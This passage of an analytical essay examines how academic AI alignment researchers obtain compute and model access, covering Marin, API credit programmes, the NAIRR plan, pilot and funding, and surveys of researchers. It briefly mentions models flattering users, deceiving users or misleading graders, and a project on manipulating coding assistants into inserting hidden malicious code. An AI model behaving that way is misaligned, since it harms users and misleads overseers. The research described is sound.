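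BLOOM had needed over a thousand participants, but Marin managed with one full-time research engineer and occasional help from PhD students, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). That post, on Google's own blog, praises the company's chips, and the lab's separate technical account is more useful on what can go wrong. Marin began on spare TPUs that Google could take back at any time, lost a quarter of them as capacity ran short, and had to move the run to a reserved cluster. Later the training became unstable, and the team tried several remedies before changing the model's architecture. A lab with a fixed cloud credit might have used it up during those attempts.

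Marin published the weights, code and training data, including the failed experiments. Alignment researchers can therefore check what text the model was trained on before it learned a particular behaviour, which is impossible with most commercial models. Comparing two versions trained on different text would still require either a second enormous donation of compute or a smaller model.

Free chips also take a lot of work to use. Tong and Zheng (2026), in *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia*, describe thousands of hours of debugging and optimisation. Most academic code is written for Nvidia GPUs, and TPUs handle it differently. Whenever the input changes shape, the software has to recompile the whole calculation, which can take minutes. In one of their projects, the number of images varied between examples, so the system recompiled for nearly every batch. They fixed this by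 adding blank images so that every example had the same number, and each training step then took milliseconds.

Another bug set a model's starting weights to values in the billions instead of around 0.03. Tong and Zheng also found that replacing selected numbers inside a model spread over many chips could make the program run out of memory, and they had to write special code to prevent this. Interpretability researchers routinely make such replacements, so they would probably have the same problem with large models. Tong and Zheng still conclude that the effort was worthwhile, because most students have no other access to hardware on this scale.

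### Free use of commercial models

AI companies offer labs API credits, which pay for text sent to and received from a model. Labs can use them to study models whose weights the owner keeps secret, which computing credits do not help with. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for topics that include alignment and misuse. Anthropic runs a similar programme specifically for research on AI safety and alignment.

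A credit of $1,000 pays for a pilot study, or a full study with short prompts. It would have covered about a third of the GPT-3 experiments in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* and less than 3% of the commercial API fees for Stanford's HELM evaluation. Prices per token have since fallen a great deal, but models that reason at length produce many more tokens. Running the most expensive model in the MedHELM medical evaluation could have used up the whole credit.

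OpenAI has also offered larger sums for safety research, announcing $10 million in grants in December 2023 for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Graduate students could win a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and other research expenses. The $75,000 for research was more than twice what the sample NSF budget left for compute over three years. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme in May 2024.

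Public money can buy API access too. Fatland and colleagues reported that CloudBank users had spent about $50,000 on OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud by May 2024. That is little more than the API bill for HELM alone, although the service had been generally available only since early 2023.

### What an API leaves out

With API access, a lab can study how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters users, changes its answer when a question is reworded, or helps with a dangerous request after refusing it once. For these experiments, an API is often better than an open-weight model because it gives access to the most capable systems and the company runs the hardware.

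The API does not return the model's activations, so the Eiffel Tower experiment is impossible. Some services show the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, which help researchers measure the model's confidence but don't show how it reached the answer. A lab may be able to fine-tune the model through the API, but the company keeps the altered weights and chooses the available methods, so a researcher who has invented a new way of training on human preferences usually cannot try it.

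Experiments run through an API can also become impossible to repeat. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many academic papers had used. After researchers objected, it kept the model available through its access programme. In January 2024 the company shut down its original GPT-3 models, including some that HELM had tested. Researchers can no longer rerun those tests, though they can still rerun the ones on OPT and BLOOM. For the company, keeping an old model online takes up chips that could serve paying customers, and few academics could cover the cost.

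Even while a model is available, the company may change the filters or hidden instructions around it. Researchers are then measuring the whole product, and can't easily tell whether a change in behaviour came from the model itself. This matters especially in alignment research, where they need to distinguish training that removes a model's tendency to give bad answers from a filter that only hides them.

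### Depending on the companies under study

Cloud companies get feedback, publicity and a generation of graduates who know their systems from these gifts. The Register treated Oracle's support for E-CAS as an attempt to catch up with its rivals in the academic market. The companies argue that they give researchers tools no university could build. In *Google Cloud supports $3M in grant credits for the NSF BIGDATA program* (Bout and Bhatia, 2017), Google staff offered academics the same infrastructure and machine learning that the company used itself. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model is good evidence for the companies' argument.

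Free access to chips does not seem to have stopped researchers from publishing criticism. Google requires recipients to publish, and Tong and Zheng thanked it for the TPUs and reported a series of bugs in the chips' software. But such complaints do Google little harm and may even help it. A paper showing that a donor's best-selling model deceives its users would be a harder test of whether donations discourage criticism.

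API programmes create a more direct conflict of interest, because the company chooses who may study its product for free. It can also see the prompts, and could train the model to pass a test before the researcher publishes it. Terms of use are another worry, and in March 2024 more than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue people who test models for safety in good faith. Companies have a legitimate reason for these terms, since a prompt that tests a safeguard may look exactly like an attempt to get past it.

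It is hard to establish whether donated credits and access have kept academics from asking awkward questions, because the companies do not generally publish the applications they reject and nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to propose. The effect on method is easier to see. A student with free API credits and no large machine will tend to test a model's behaviour, because that is all the credits allow.

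If a public agency pays for the API, as with CloudBank, the company no longer chooses which academics get free access, but it still sets the terms of use, keeps the weights and decides when to withdraw the model. Companies also donate computing to the NAIRR pilot, including one million H100-hours from the cloud provider Voltage Park.

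## The National AI Research Resource

Congress took the first step towards a national computing service for AI researchers in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to form a task force to study whether such a service was feasible and plan how to run it, but it did not fund any computers. The resulting service, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), opened to applications from researchers in January 2024, three years after the Act became law and more than three and a half years after the GPT-3 paper.

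### The access problem

The task force started in June 2021 with 12 experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google Cloud. They held 11 public meetings and sent their plan to the president and Congress in January 2023.

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) describes an "access divide" in AI research, much of which needed large datasets and a lot of computing power that few people outside rich companies and universities could get. The task force blamed this divide for a brain drain from universities to a few companies. It also thought the divide kept the field narrow, and that a narrow group of developers was more likely to build biased systems. Only about 20% of the people who earned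 AI doctorates in North America in 2020 were women.

The claim about brain drain is consistent with what universities could afford at the time. The link between computing and diversity is weaker, because most people choose a field of study long before they need a supercomputer.

The task force also seems to have overstated the cost of training smaller models. It gave a figure of about $1.6 million for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training GPT-2, a model of that size, cost $13,000 to $43,000 in cloud computing. The task force's figure presumably covers many training runs, since it noted that cost depends on how many a project needs. A reader in Congress could easily have concluded that a university could not afford to train even GPT-2.

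### How the NAIRR was supposed to work

The task force proposed that federal agencies pay universities, national laboratories and cloud companies to supply computing, data and training, rather than rely on one large government computer. Researchers would reach all of these resources through a single website. A committee of agencies would set the strategy. The NSF, which most of the task force preferred as the programme's home, would supervise an independent organisation that ran it day to day.

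Academics, students, non-profits, government researchers and small companies with federal grants could use the NAIRR. They could get access in two main ways. An agency could award computing together with a research grant, so that a lab would no longer win funding for a project and then fail to get the computing time. Other researchers would apply to the organisation running the NAIRR. For about $1,000 worth of computing, they would fill in a short form and get an answer within two weeks. At the 2026 price of $3.85 per H100-hour, $1,000 buys 260 hours, far more than needed to run 100,000 statements through a model of GPT-3's size and train a probe on the results.

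Expert panels would review larger requests quarterly, and applicants would have to say who was funding the research. The NAIRR would supply the machines, but a lab would still need a grant or other income to pay its students.

The planned first phase of the NAIRR would offer 48 to 60 million hours a year on four-GPU servers. The NAIRR Task Force calculated that this would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or serve 25,000 people and leave enough for up to 40 teams a year to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. On those figures, each team would have at least 2.3 million GPU-hours, nearly three times what the GPT-3 run takes on A100s, which leaves room for failed runs. Capacity would then triple by about the end of the second year, and at least one machine would be able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

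If Congress had fully funded the National AI Research Resource, American academics could have pretrained models that they could not pretrain with NSF grants, campus clusters or cloud credits. But one GPT-3-sized project would have used as much computing as 625 ordinary users, so the panels would have had to decide how often such a project was worth that much computing.

### The $2.6 billion budget

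The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with $750 million of new purchases every two years so that part of the equipment would always be recent. Running the NAIRR would cost $70 million in the first year and $60 million in each later year. An outside evaluator would get $5 million a year.

The task force based its total on what one agency had spent on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. Demand had exceeded supply, and the task force calculated that meeting it would have required just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53,000 per user. It then allowed for growth in the field and added the cost of data, software and training.

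This method assumes that a typical NAIRR user needs about as much computing as a typical user of existing research machines. The assumption is reasonable for someone who fine-tunes small models, but it works badly for large language models, where a few dozen teams can use half the system and the biggest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The $2.6 billion would have bought a good service for ordinary academic AI but would not have kept universities near the frontier for long.

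### Was alignment a purpose?

The plan set four goals for the NAIRR: to encourage innovation, increase the diversity of researchers, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. Alignment was not among these goals, but the task force named AI safety as an area that could benefit, along with auditing, testing and bias reduction. It also defined AI research to include safety, robustness and interpretability, so alignment researchers could have applied.

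Most of the detail under "trustworthy AI" is about privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The task force wanted an ethics board, annual training for every user and a way to quarantine datasets with legal or discriminatory problems. It suggested tracking progress with measures such as the number of tools for trustworthy AI, papers on AI ethics and visits to ethics training pages. It also asked the NAIRR's operator to report the share of machine time spent on environmental research, but not the share spent on safety research. This omission suggests that the government probably didn't regard alignment as a main reason to buy the machines.

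People who cared about alignment had a chance to influence the plan. OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2023) lists responses to the task force's interim report from Anthropic and from two groups that included the AI safety researchers Samuel Bowman and Andrew Critch.

Another response came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, argued that researchers would increasingly need access to models as well as computing. They expected companies to stop letting people download their best models. Research on an existing model was also very cheap. They worked out that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably sent fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens and received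 answers of similar length. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, that comes to

20,000 × 20 × $0.06 / 1,000 = $24

while training PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022, had cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million.

Heim and Anderljung wanted the NAIRR to host large models and let researchers study them over the internet. Unlike a normal commercial API, the service would support interpretability research and fine-tuning. Researchers could also spend their NAIRR allocation on models hosted by companies. This proposal suited alignment research better than raw computing time, because it would have given researchers both access to models and the compute to study them. Heim and Anderljung admitted that it would be difficult to persuade companies to take part, and suggested paying them and protecting their models with strong security.

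The draft law in the task force's final report lists computing, data, educational tools and testbeds as the NAIRR's resources, but does not include such a platform. The prediction about downloads was partly right. Companies kept their best models private, but Meta and others released the weights of large models, which made a government hosting service less urgent than it had looked in June 2022.

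Heim and Anderljung also worried about what people might build with the NAIRR. They proposed more safety review for projects that requested more computing, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The final plan set a higher bar for larger requests, but applicants mainly had to justify the science and the amount of computing, and the ethical review concentrated on privacy and rights. Neither check would necessarily identify a model with dangerous abilities.

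### The CREATE AI Act

In July 2023, members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in the House and the Senate. The bill was based on the task force's plan and would have made the NAIRR a permanent programme under the NSF. Committees in both chambers approved versions of it in 2024, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in the House that March.

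Congress decides on spending separately, so passing the bill would not by itself have funded any GPUs. But a law would have made it easier to ask for the money every year. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reports that Biden administration officials thought formal approval was important because the full NAIRR would need significant funding. The NSF eventually started building a permanent NAIRR with its normal budget.

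### The pilot and its machines

The task force had suggested that agencies could open existing machines to AI researchers while they built the full system. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI required the NSF to start such a pilot within 90 days. The NSF launched it in January 2024.

The pilot's public computing came from six existing sources. The largest was Summit, and the others were Frontera and Lonestar6 in Texas, Delta in Illinois, Neocortex in Pittsburgh and a collection of experimental AI systems at Argonne National Laboratory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many of these systems were close to full and also served other sciences. The pilot therefore gave AI researchers a larger share of public computing but added little to the total.

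CSET estimated that the six sources could together perform 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, which it equated to about 5,000 H100s. That conversion implies roughly 754 teraFLOPS per chip, the speed of a slower version of the H100. At the 989 teraFLOPS per chip in the earlier cost table, the pilot had the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s. Both figures are far below the more than 150,000 H100s that Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought.

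Summit supplied 87.5% of this capacity and was due to close in October 2024. The rest was equivalent to about 620 H100s by CSET's conversion. By comparison, Harvard's Kempner Institute now has 808 H100s and H200s for one university. Summit was also awkward to use for alignment research because applicants had to propose projects that needed at least 20% of it, or more than 5,500 GPUs.

The NAIRR had only part of each machine's time. CSET multiplied the speed of each system by the hours that the pilot had allocated on it, and got about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Dividing by GPT-3's training compute gives

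(3.2 × 10^24) / (3.14 × 10^23) ≈ 10

so the whole allocation equalled about ten GPT-3 runs if every chip worked at full speed. At a realistic 20% to 40% utilisation it was two to four.

CSET's estimate has other weaknesses, most of which CSET acknowledges. It ignores memory and the differences between systems, some of which were poorly suited to training neural networks. It leaves out 750,000 hours that the pilot had not assigned to a particular machine, and it is unclear how much of Delta and Lonestar6 was available to AI researchers. It covers the public machines only as they were in the first half of 2024, so it misses later additions and most of what companies contributed.

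Many projects also had to share the total. If 100 projects had split it equally and reached 20% utilisation, each would have had 6.4 × 10^21 useful FLOP. That is 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, but slightly more than the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used. An average share was therefore enough for a serious alignment experiment on a model that someone else had trained, provided the lab got suitable machines and could make its software run on them.

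### What companies gave

Companies and non-profits offered the pilot computing, software, data and access to their models. The NSF assigns dollar values to some of these contributions, totaling about $57 million. Nvidia promised $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in Azure cloud credits. Voltage Park later added a million H100-hours.

The table compares the main gifts of computing with the public allocation. For gifts in dollars, the lower number uses the 2022 cost of a GPT-3-sized run, $2.5 million, and the higher number uses the 2026 cost, $0.85 million.

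| Source | Amount | GPT-3-sized runs |
|---|---|---|
| Public machines, to mid-2024 | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed | 2 to 4 |
| Voltage Park | 1 million H100-hours | 4 to 5 |
| Nvidia | $24 million of cloud computing | 10 to 28 |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits | 8 to 24 |

These numbers probably overstate the companies' contribution relative to public computing. Companies can value their donations at list price, credits are also spent on storage and other services, and the figure for public computing covers only the first months of the pilot. Even so, private computing seems to have been at least as important as public computing, and it used newer chips.

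Very little of the $57 million was specifically for safety. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, which is less than 2% of the total. The full amount would still be useful, as it would cover the commercial API bill for Stanford's HELM evaluation 26 times. IBM contributed datasets and benchmarks that partly concerned safety and trust. Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company, gave 10 researchers access to its Claude model for projects related to climate change.

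Alignment researchers could also apply for the general computing resources, so the small earmark did not limit how much safety work the pilot could support. Its size suggests that safety was not the donors' main priority.

### The first projects

The pilot's first call for proposals, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, was the closest the programme came to asking for alignment research. The topics included testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret, defending them against attacks, and ensuring that a model's behaviour fits society's values and meets safety guarantees. A proposal to study how language models learn to mislead human graders would have fitted well.

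In May 2024 the NSF and the Department of Energy awarded computing time to the first 35 projects. Their subjects included AI safety and deepfake detection, but also medical diagnosis, environmental protection and materials engineering. "Trustworthy AI" evidently covered a good deal of applied science, so the 35 should not all be counted as safety projects, let alone alignment projects.

The pilot later opened to AI research in general. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five of the more than 600 projects that it had supported by early 2026. They can be sorted by what the researchers were mainly trying to find out:

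| Project | University | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Northeastern | Language-model safety: how large models process information internally |
| MalInstructCoder | Louisiana at Lafayette | Language-model safety: whether attackers can make coding assistants insert malicious code |
| KnotGym | Cornell | Capability: how well AI reasons about knots in a 3D simulation |
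| Pest identification | AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture | Application: recognising insects, weeds and plant diseases |
| Cervical cancer treatment | UC San Diego | Application: planning radiotherapy |

MalInstructCoder is a borderline case. It tested whether someone could manipulate a coding assistant into producing output that looked normal but contained hidden malicious code. That is normally a security problem, but it counts as language-model safety here because the assistant ends up working against its user. A stricter definition of alignment would leave it out.

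The five examples show that academics could get NAIRR computing for work on language-model safety. Two of the five were on that subject, but this is no guide to its share of the whole programme. The sample is tiny, and the NSF picked these projects to advertise the NAIRR. The NSF gives no breakdown of all the projects by subject.

The Northeastern project is itself a shared service. It lets researchers examine and experiment on the internals of large models that run on DeltaAI, a newer machine in Illinois. Students can use it without a copy of the weights or a server big enough to hold them. Heim and Anderljung asked for something quite like this in 2022, but the service relies on models with open weights, so researchers cannot use it to study the internals of models that companies keep secret.

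### From pilot to permanent programme

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the NAIRR continued, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean organisation to run it. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals that September, when the pilot had served over 400 research teams. A year later, the NSF reported more than 800 research projects.

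The NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the new NAIRR Operations Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that San Diego will receive $35 million over five years. The operations centre will run the NAIRR's website, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train users. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for proposals, the award covers operations and coordination but not research or the purchase of infrastructure such as computers.

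In August 2026 the NSF also announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will bring together universities, state governments, companies and philanthropists. In *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026), Granted expects about ten awards, at most one per state, and interprets the rules as funding staff instead of GPUs. Granted sells help with grant applications, so its interpretation may be less reliable than the rules themselves. Funding for staff would still be useful, since universities are often short of engineers. Proposals were due on 4 November 2026.

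The NSF has also changed the programme's goals. It has dropped diversity and replaced "trustworthy AI" with a goal to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". That gives alignment research a slightly stronger case for using the NAIRR than it had under the 2023 goals. But the NSF still does not name alignment as a purpose, and most of what it writes about the programme concerns scientific discovery, the economy and training workers. According to Bruch, the operations centre fits the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI.

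Labs have meanwhile had more trouble getting money for things other than compute. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NSF began terminating many grants in April 2025, mostly because officials thought they focused too much on diversity. Some of the terminated grants were for work on deepfake detection, which was also a subject of the pilot's first projects. A lab that loses its grant can't do much with free GPU-hours because it can't pay researchers to use them.

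### Too little money

By late 2026 the NAIRR was much smaller than the system the task force had designed. The operations centre gets an average of $7 million a year, less than an eighth of the planned $60 million. The centre and the hubs together bring new funding to $135 million, about 5% of the $2.6 billion.

The main shortfall is in computing. The plan required $375 million a year for computers, data and other resources. The NSF office responsible for the agency's research computing awarded $249 million in the 2025 fiscal year for all its programmes, from networks to software (NSF, 2026). Even if the office had spent everything on the NAIRR, it would have fallen a third short of the plan's requirement.

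The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NSF, which pays for its largest new machine from a separate construction account. That machine belongs to the Leadership-Class Computing Facility at the University of Texas. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas centre, expects it to provide the computing that NAIRR users need for large projects. The donated computing does not appear in the NSF's budget either.

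CSET called the pilot a significant first step but thought it could train large models only a few times a year, so broad access would remain limited. At one stage the pilot had approved 350 projects out of more than 600 requests, and it may still have been considering some of the rest. This points to real demand, though a request is little evidence of whether the research would have gone ahead on another machine.

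Despite its small size, the pilot could supply enough GPU-hours for alignment researchers to fine-tune an open model or study its internals. The 2023 plan would also have let several groups a year pretrain a GPT-3-sized model twice to see how the training text affects its honesty, which the pilot could not support.

### Dependence on companies

In 2021, before the NAIRR existed, two research institutes, AI Now and Data & Society, told the task force that a national resource built on the big technology companies' clouds would make academics more dependent on those companies. They have proved partly right, since companies supplied so much of the pilot's computing. The companies made these commitments for the pilot phase, so the permanent programme will need either further contributions from them or money to replace those contributions.

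The NSF argues that a partnership achieves more than either side could alone, because academics get current hardware without waiting years for the government to buy it, and the government can concentrate on early, risky research that companies neglect. The claim about hardware is convincing, since one company's gift of H100-hours provided about as much useful computing as the pilot's entire early allocation on public machines.

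The NAIRR's dependence on corporate donations matters most for alignment research when a company donates access to its own model, which the company still controls. The NAIRR makes it easier to study open-weight models on donated GPUs, but it cannot open up closed ones.

### Arriving after 2022

The NAIRR also came too late for the period when the shortage was worst. It supplied no computing between the release of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the release of the first open models of GPT-3's size in 2022. The task force took eighteen months to write its plan, and the pilot followed a year later. Under the task force's schedule, even if Congress had acted promptly in early 2023, a basic service would not have started until late 2024, and the full service until about 2027.

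Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because a programme that spends billions across many agencies needs rules, and Congress had asked the task force to settle nine questions, including security, privacy and civil rights. The pilot showed that the government could move faster when it used machines it already had. The first call for proposals came about three months after Biden's order, and the first awards four months after that. Most of the machines, including Summit, were already running in 2021, so the government could have tried the same thing then if somebody had decided that academic AI research deserved a larger share of their time.

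The NAIRR therefore can't show what academics would have done with more computing from 2019 to 2022, but it does offer a later, less clear test. From 2024, academics could apply for public and donated computing, download capable models and respond to a call for proposals that explicitly included safety. If lack of compute had been the main obstacle, alignment proposals should have become more common once the pilot opened. An increase would not prove this, however, because the topic was also becoming more popular and the pilot's first call favoured it. A small number of proposals would be stronger evidence that compute was not the main obstacle, at least for experiments the pilot could support.

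## How far researchers were held back by lack of compute

Universities made most of the largest AI models in the early 2010s but very few ten years later, which suggests that they could no longer afford to make them. But when CSET surveyed American AI researchers in 2022, they generally put skilled people ahead of computing power. Both findings can be true because the largest models were a small and unusually expensive part of AI research, and most respondents probably worked on something cheaper.

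### Counting the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic labs made about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable machine-learning models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone made 81%. These figures cover the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, from a database of about 650. The database includes models that improved on the best existing results, had historical importance or ranked in the most-cited tenth of AI publications from their period.

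The trend looks even stronger among the ten largest models, ranked by number of parameters instead of compute. Industry's share of these models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, as a three-year average.

Universities have not recovered since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87, academics made one, and companies and academics together made five. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the count is not exhaustive. University teams trained at least two large language models that year, Marin's and the Swiss model Apertus, so at least one of them must be missing from the list or in a different category.

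The academic share of large models can fall even when universities make as many as before. If universities make ten a year while companies go from making five to making 90, the academic share drops from 67% to 10%.

The standard for a "large" model also kept rising. If the compute used for training doubles every six months, it grows about a millionfold in ten years. A lab whose compute doubled every two years would have 32 times as much by then, but would still have dropped far out of the top quarter.

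The way notable models were chosen could also bias the result. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded models that qualified as notable only through wide use or prominent deployment, because companies with many customers meet those criteria more easily. The remaining criteria may still favour companies, since very large models tend to set records and attract citations.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware described in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. Teams with at least one industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as purely academic teams did. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. The comparison uses the machines' theoretical peak speed, so it doesn't account for how long they ran. The sample size is unclear, because a chart caption refers to 2,333 papers, while the methods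 section describes a random sample of 519, of which only 109 had enough information to estimate training compute.

### Academics kept publishing

Universities kept a much larger share of published research than of the largest models. In 2020, 62% of papers at leading AI conferences had no industry co-author, down from 78% in 2000.

Many publicly funded labs evidently also kept studying large models. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for papers about foundation models, a category that includes large language models, at eight major conferences. Their share of accepted papers grew from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Among these papers and some rejected submissions, 4,851 had a senior author from a university and 1,425 had one from a company. Few papers gave details of their funding, but about 85% of those that named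 a type of funder had government money.

Most of this work used little compute by industry standards. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and only papers about pretraining used significantly more than the rest. Pretraining accounted for 13% of the papers, while nearly half were about running existing models and 36% about training them further.

Papers often understate how many GPUs a project used. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and, for 140 papers, could compare the published GPU count with the one the author gave. In 46% of these, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, sometimes for experiments left out of the final version.

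*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language research from 2020 to 2025. The median hardware speed rose from 91 to 1,248 teraFLOP/s, the peak speed of four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, only 12% used more than eight. Papers with industry authors reported more powerful hardware, as at NeurIPS. The most powerful machines were concentrated in work on agents, programming models and language modelling, and the least powerful in older subjects such as syntax.

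Labs with modest hardware could still write influential papers. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the total reported hardware capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as year and topic, Chen and colleagues found that having ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

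Neither dataset includes experiments that labs couldn't run, because those produced no papers. Hao and colleagues did examine submissions rejected from one conference, which had used somewhat fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but those were finished papers too. Publication data therefore can't show whether the typical project used four GPUs because that was enough or because the lab had no more.

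### Other causes of the decline

Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a link between compute and the academic share of research in the 25 machine-learning topics with the most publications. They counted compute-related words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts from 2012 to 2021. A 10% increase in these words was associated with a 1.7% fall in the proportion of papers by purely academic teams. Within language modelling, the fall was 2.8%. Lack of compute would produce this pattern, but so would commercial interest. Companies put both their researchers and their GPUs into subjects that could lead to products, which increases their share of the papers on those subjects.

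Pay is another possible cause. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. If people who can train large models leave for higher salaries, the academic share will fall even if universities have plenty of GPUs. Some may have left because companies had the GPUs, which would make compute an indirect cause. Most academics in CSET's survey did not see compute as a major reason to move to industry, but this group excludes people who had already left academia for that reason.

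Academics may also have had less reason to build large models. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a company can profit from a small improvement in a well-explored area, while a university researcher gets little credit for one.

Cases where researchers were given compute provide better evidence that it mattered. A notable fraction of the large models made outside industry came from Chinese organisations, and China's government-sponsored labs receive exceptional funding and compute. France's BLOOM followed an unusually large public allocation of compute, and Marin's model depended on Google's chips. In all these cases, researchers outside the big companies trained large models once they had the compute. They had also found engineers and chosen to focus on one big model, so compute alone may not have been enough.

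The evidence of a shortage is more direct in Canada, where academic demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013 and the platform could meet only about 20% of it. The true shortage was probably smaller, because researchers who expect to receive a fraction of what they request have a reason to ask for more than they need.

Lack of compute was therefore probably a major cause of the decline in large academic models, though no one has measured how much of the decline it caused. Its effect on alignment research is indirect and less obvious, because most alignment experiments start from a model that someone else has trained. But if a university had been able to pretrain its own GPT-3 in 2021, its researchers would not have needed OpenAI's weights to study the internals of a model that size.

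### What AI researchers told CSET

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of CSET's survey, which ran mainly in June 2022. CSET emailed about 27,000 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added about 3,900 industry workers found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

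In the survey, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the previous five years, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Respondents rated each factor separately.

Respondents also had to choose what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Hiring researchers, programmers or engineers was the first choice of 52%, while about a fifth chose compute and a similar number chose data. This is a good test of priorities, but the answer depends on the size of the budget. A professor with a $500,000 grant who gets another $500,000 can hire a postdoctoral researcher for several years, but still can't pretrain GPT-3. Hiring the researcher would be sensible even if a lack of compute kept the professor from working on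 large models.

Academics reported spending much less on compute than industry researchers did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive projects. Gelles and colleagues considered GPU-hours the better measure because more people could report them, and because academics using a machine their university already owns may put the cost at zero. But an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one. In the training runs described earlier, an A100 did about four times as much useful arithmetic per hour as a V100, so projects with equal GPU-hours could differ greatly in the amount of computing done.

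Most people with AI jobs in industry have never trained a frontier model, and a sample of 120 is unlikely to include many who have. So the survey compares academics with ordinary industry researchers, whereas the model counts compare them with a few exceptionally well-equipped labs.

Some answers point to a growing shortage in universities. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over two years. The heaviest users of compute worried most about having enough in future, especially those in academia. Yet academics as a whole were not significantly more concerned than industry researchers about the next ten years.

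### Their views on a national resource

CSET also asked what the government should provide. Grant funding was the most popular choice, with 325 selections, followed by compute with 268, data with 238 and technical staff with 148. Researchers can spend grants on whatever they lack, including compute, so the preference for grants does not mean they had enough compute.

Of the 85 people who added comments on the idea of a national AI research resource, 38 mentioned compute, and most of those thought it would be useful. One complained that reviewers often rejected papers for having too few experiments when the authors lacked the compute to run more. Eight doubted that a compute-heavy approach was right, and five doubted that government machines would stay up to date and accessible. Another respondent preferred long-term investment in people to hardware that would last three to five years.

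A few comments were about access to models. One person wanted open-source, pretrained versions of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. More GPU-hours would have met that request only if they were enough to train such a model from scratch.

### What language researchers reported

For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), Lee, Puerto and colleagues collected 312 responses from language researchers in July 2021 through Twitter and the mailing list of the field's main professional association. In the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects because they lacked compute. About 62% of those who said how many GPUs they had reported fewer than eight.

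As in CSET's survey, there was no evidence that industry researchers in general had significantly more compute than academics. But fifteen respondents, each with more than 100 GPUs, had 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in this survey. Gaps between averages, such as the fivefold one at NeurIPS, may also be due in large part to a few very large clusters.

Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, but they had the least trouble running their experiments. They may have chosen projects that fit their machines, or their work may have needed less compute.

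The two surveys' results are closer than they first appear. In CSET's survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, so about 57% had rejected at least one.

| | Lee and colleagues | Gelles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2021 | Mainly June 2022 |
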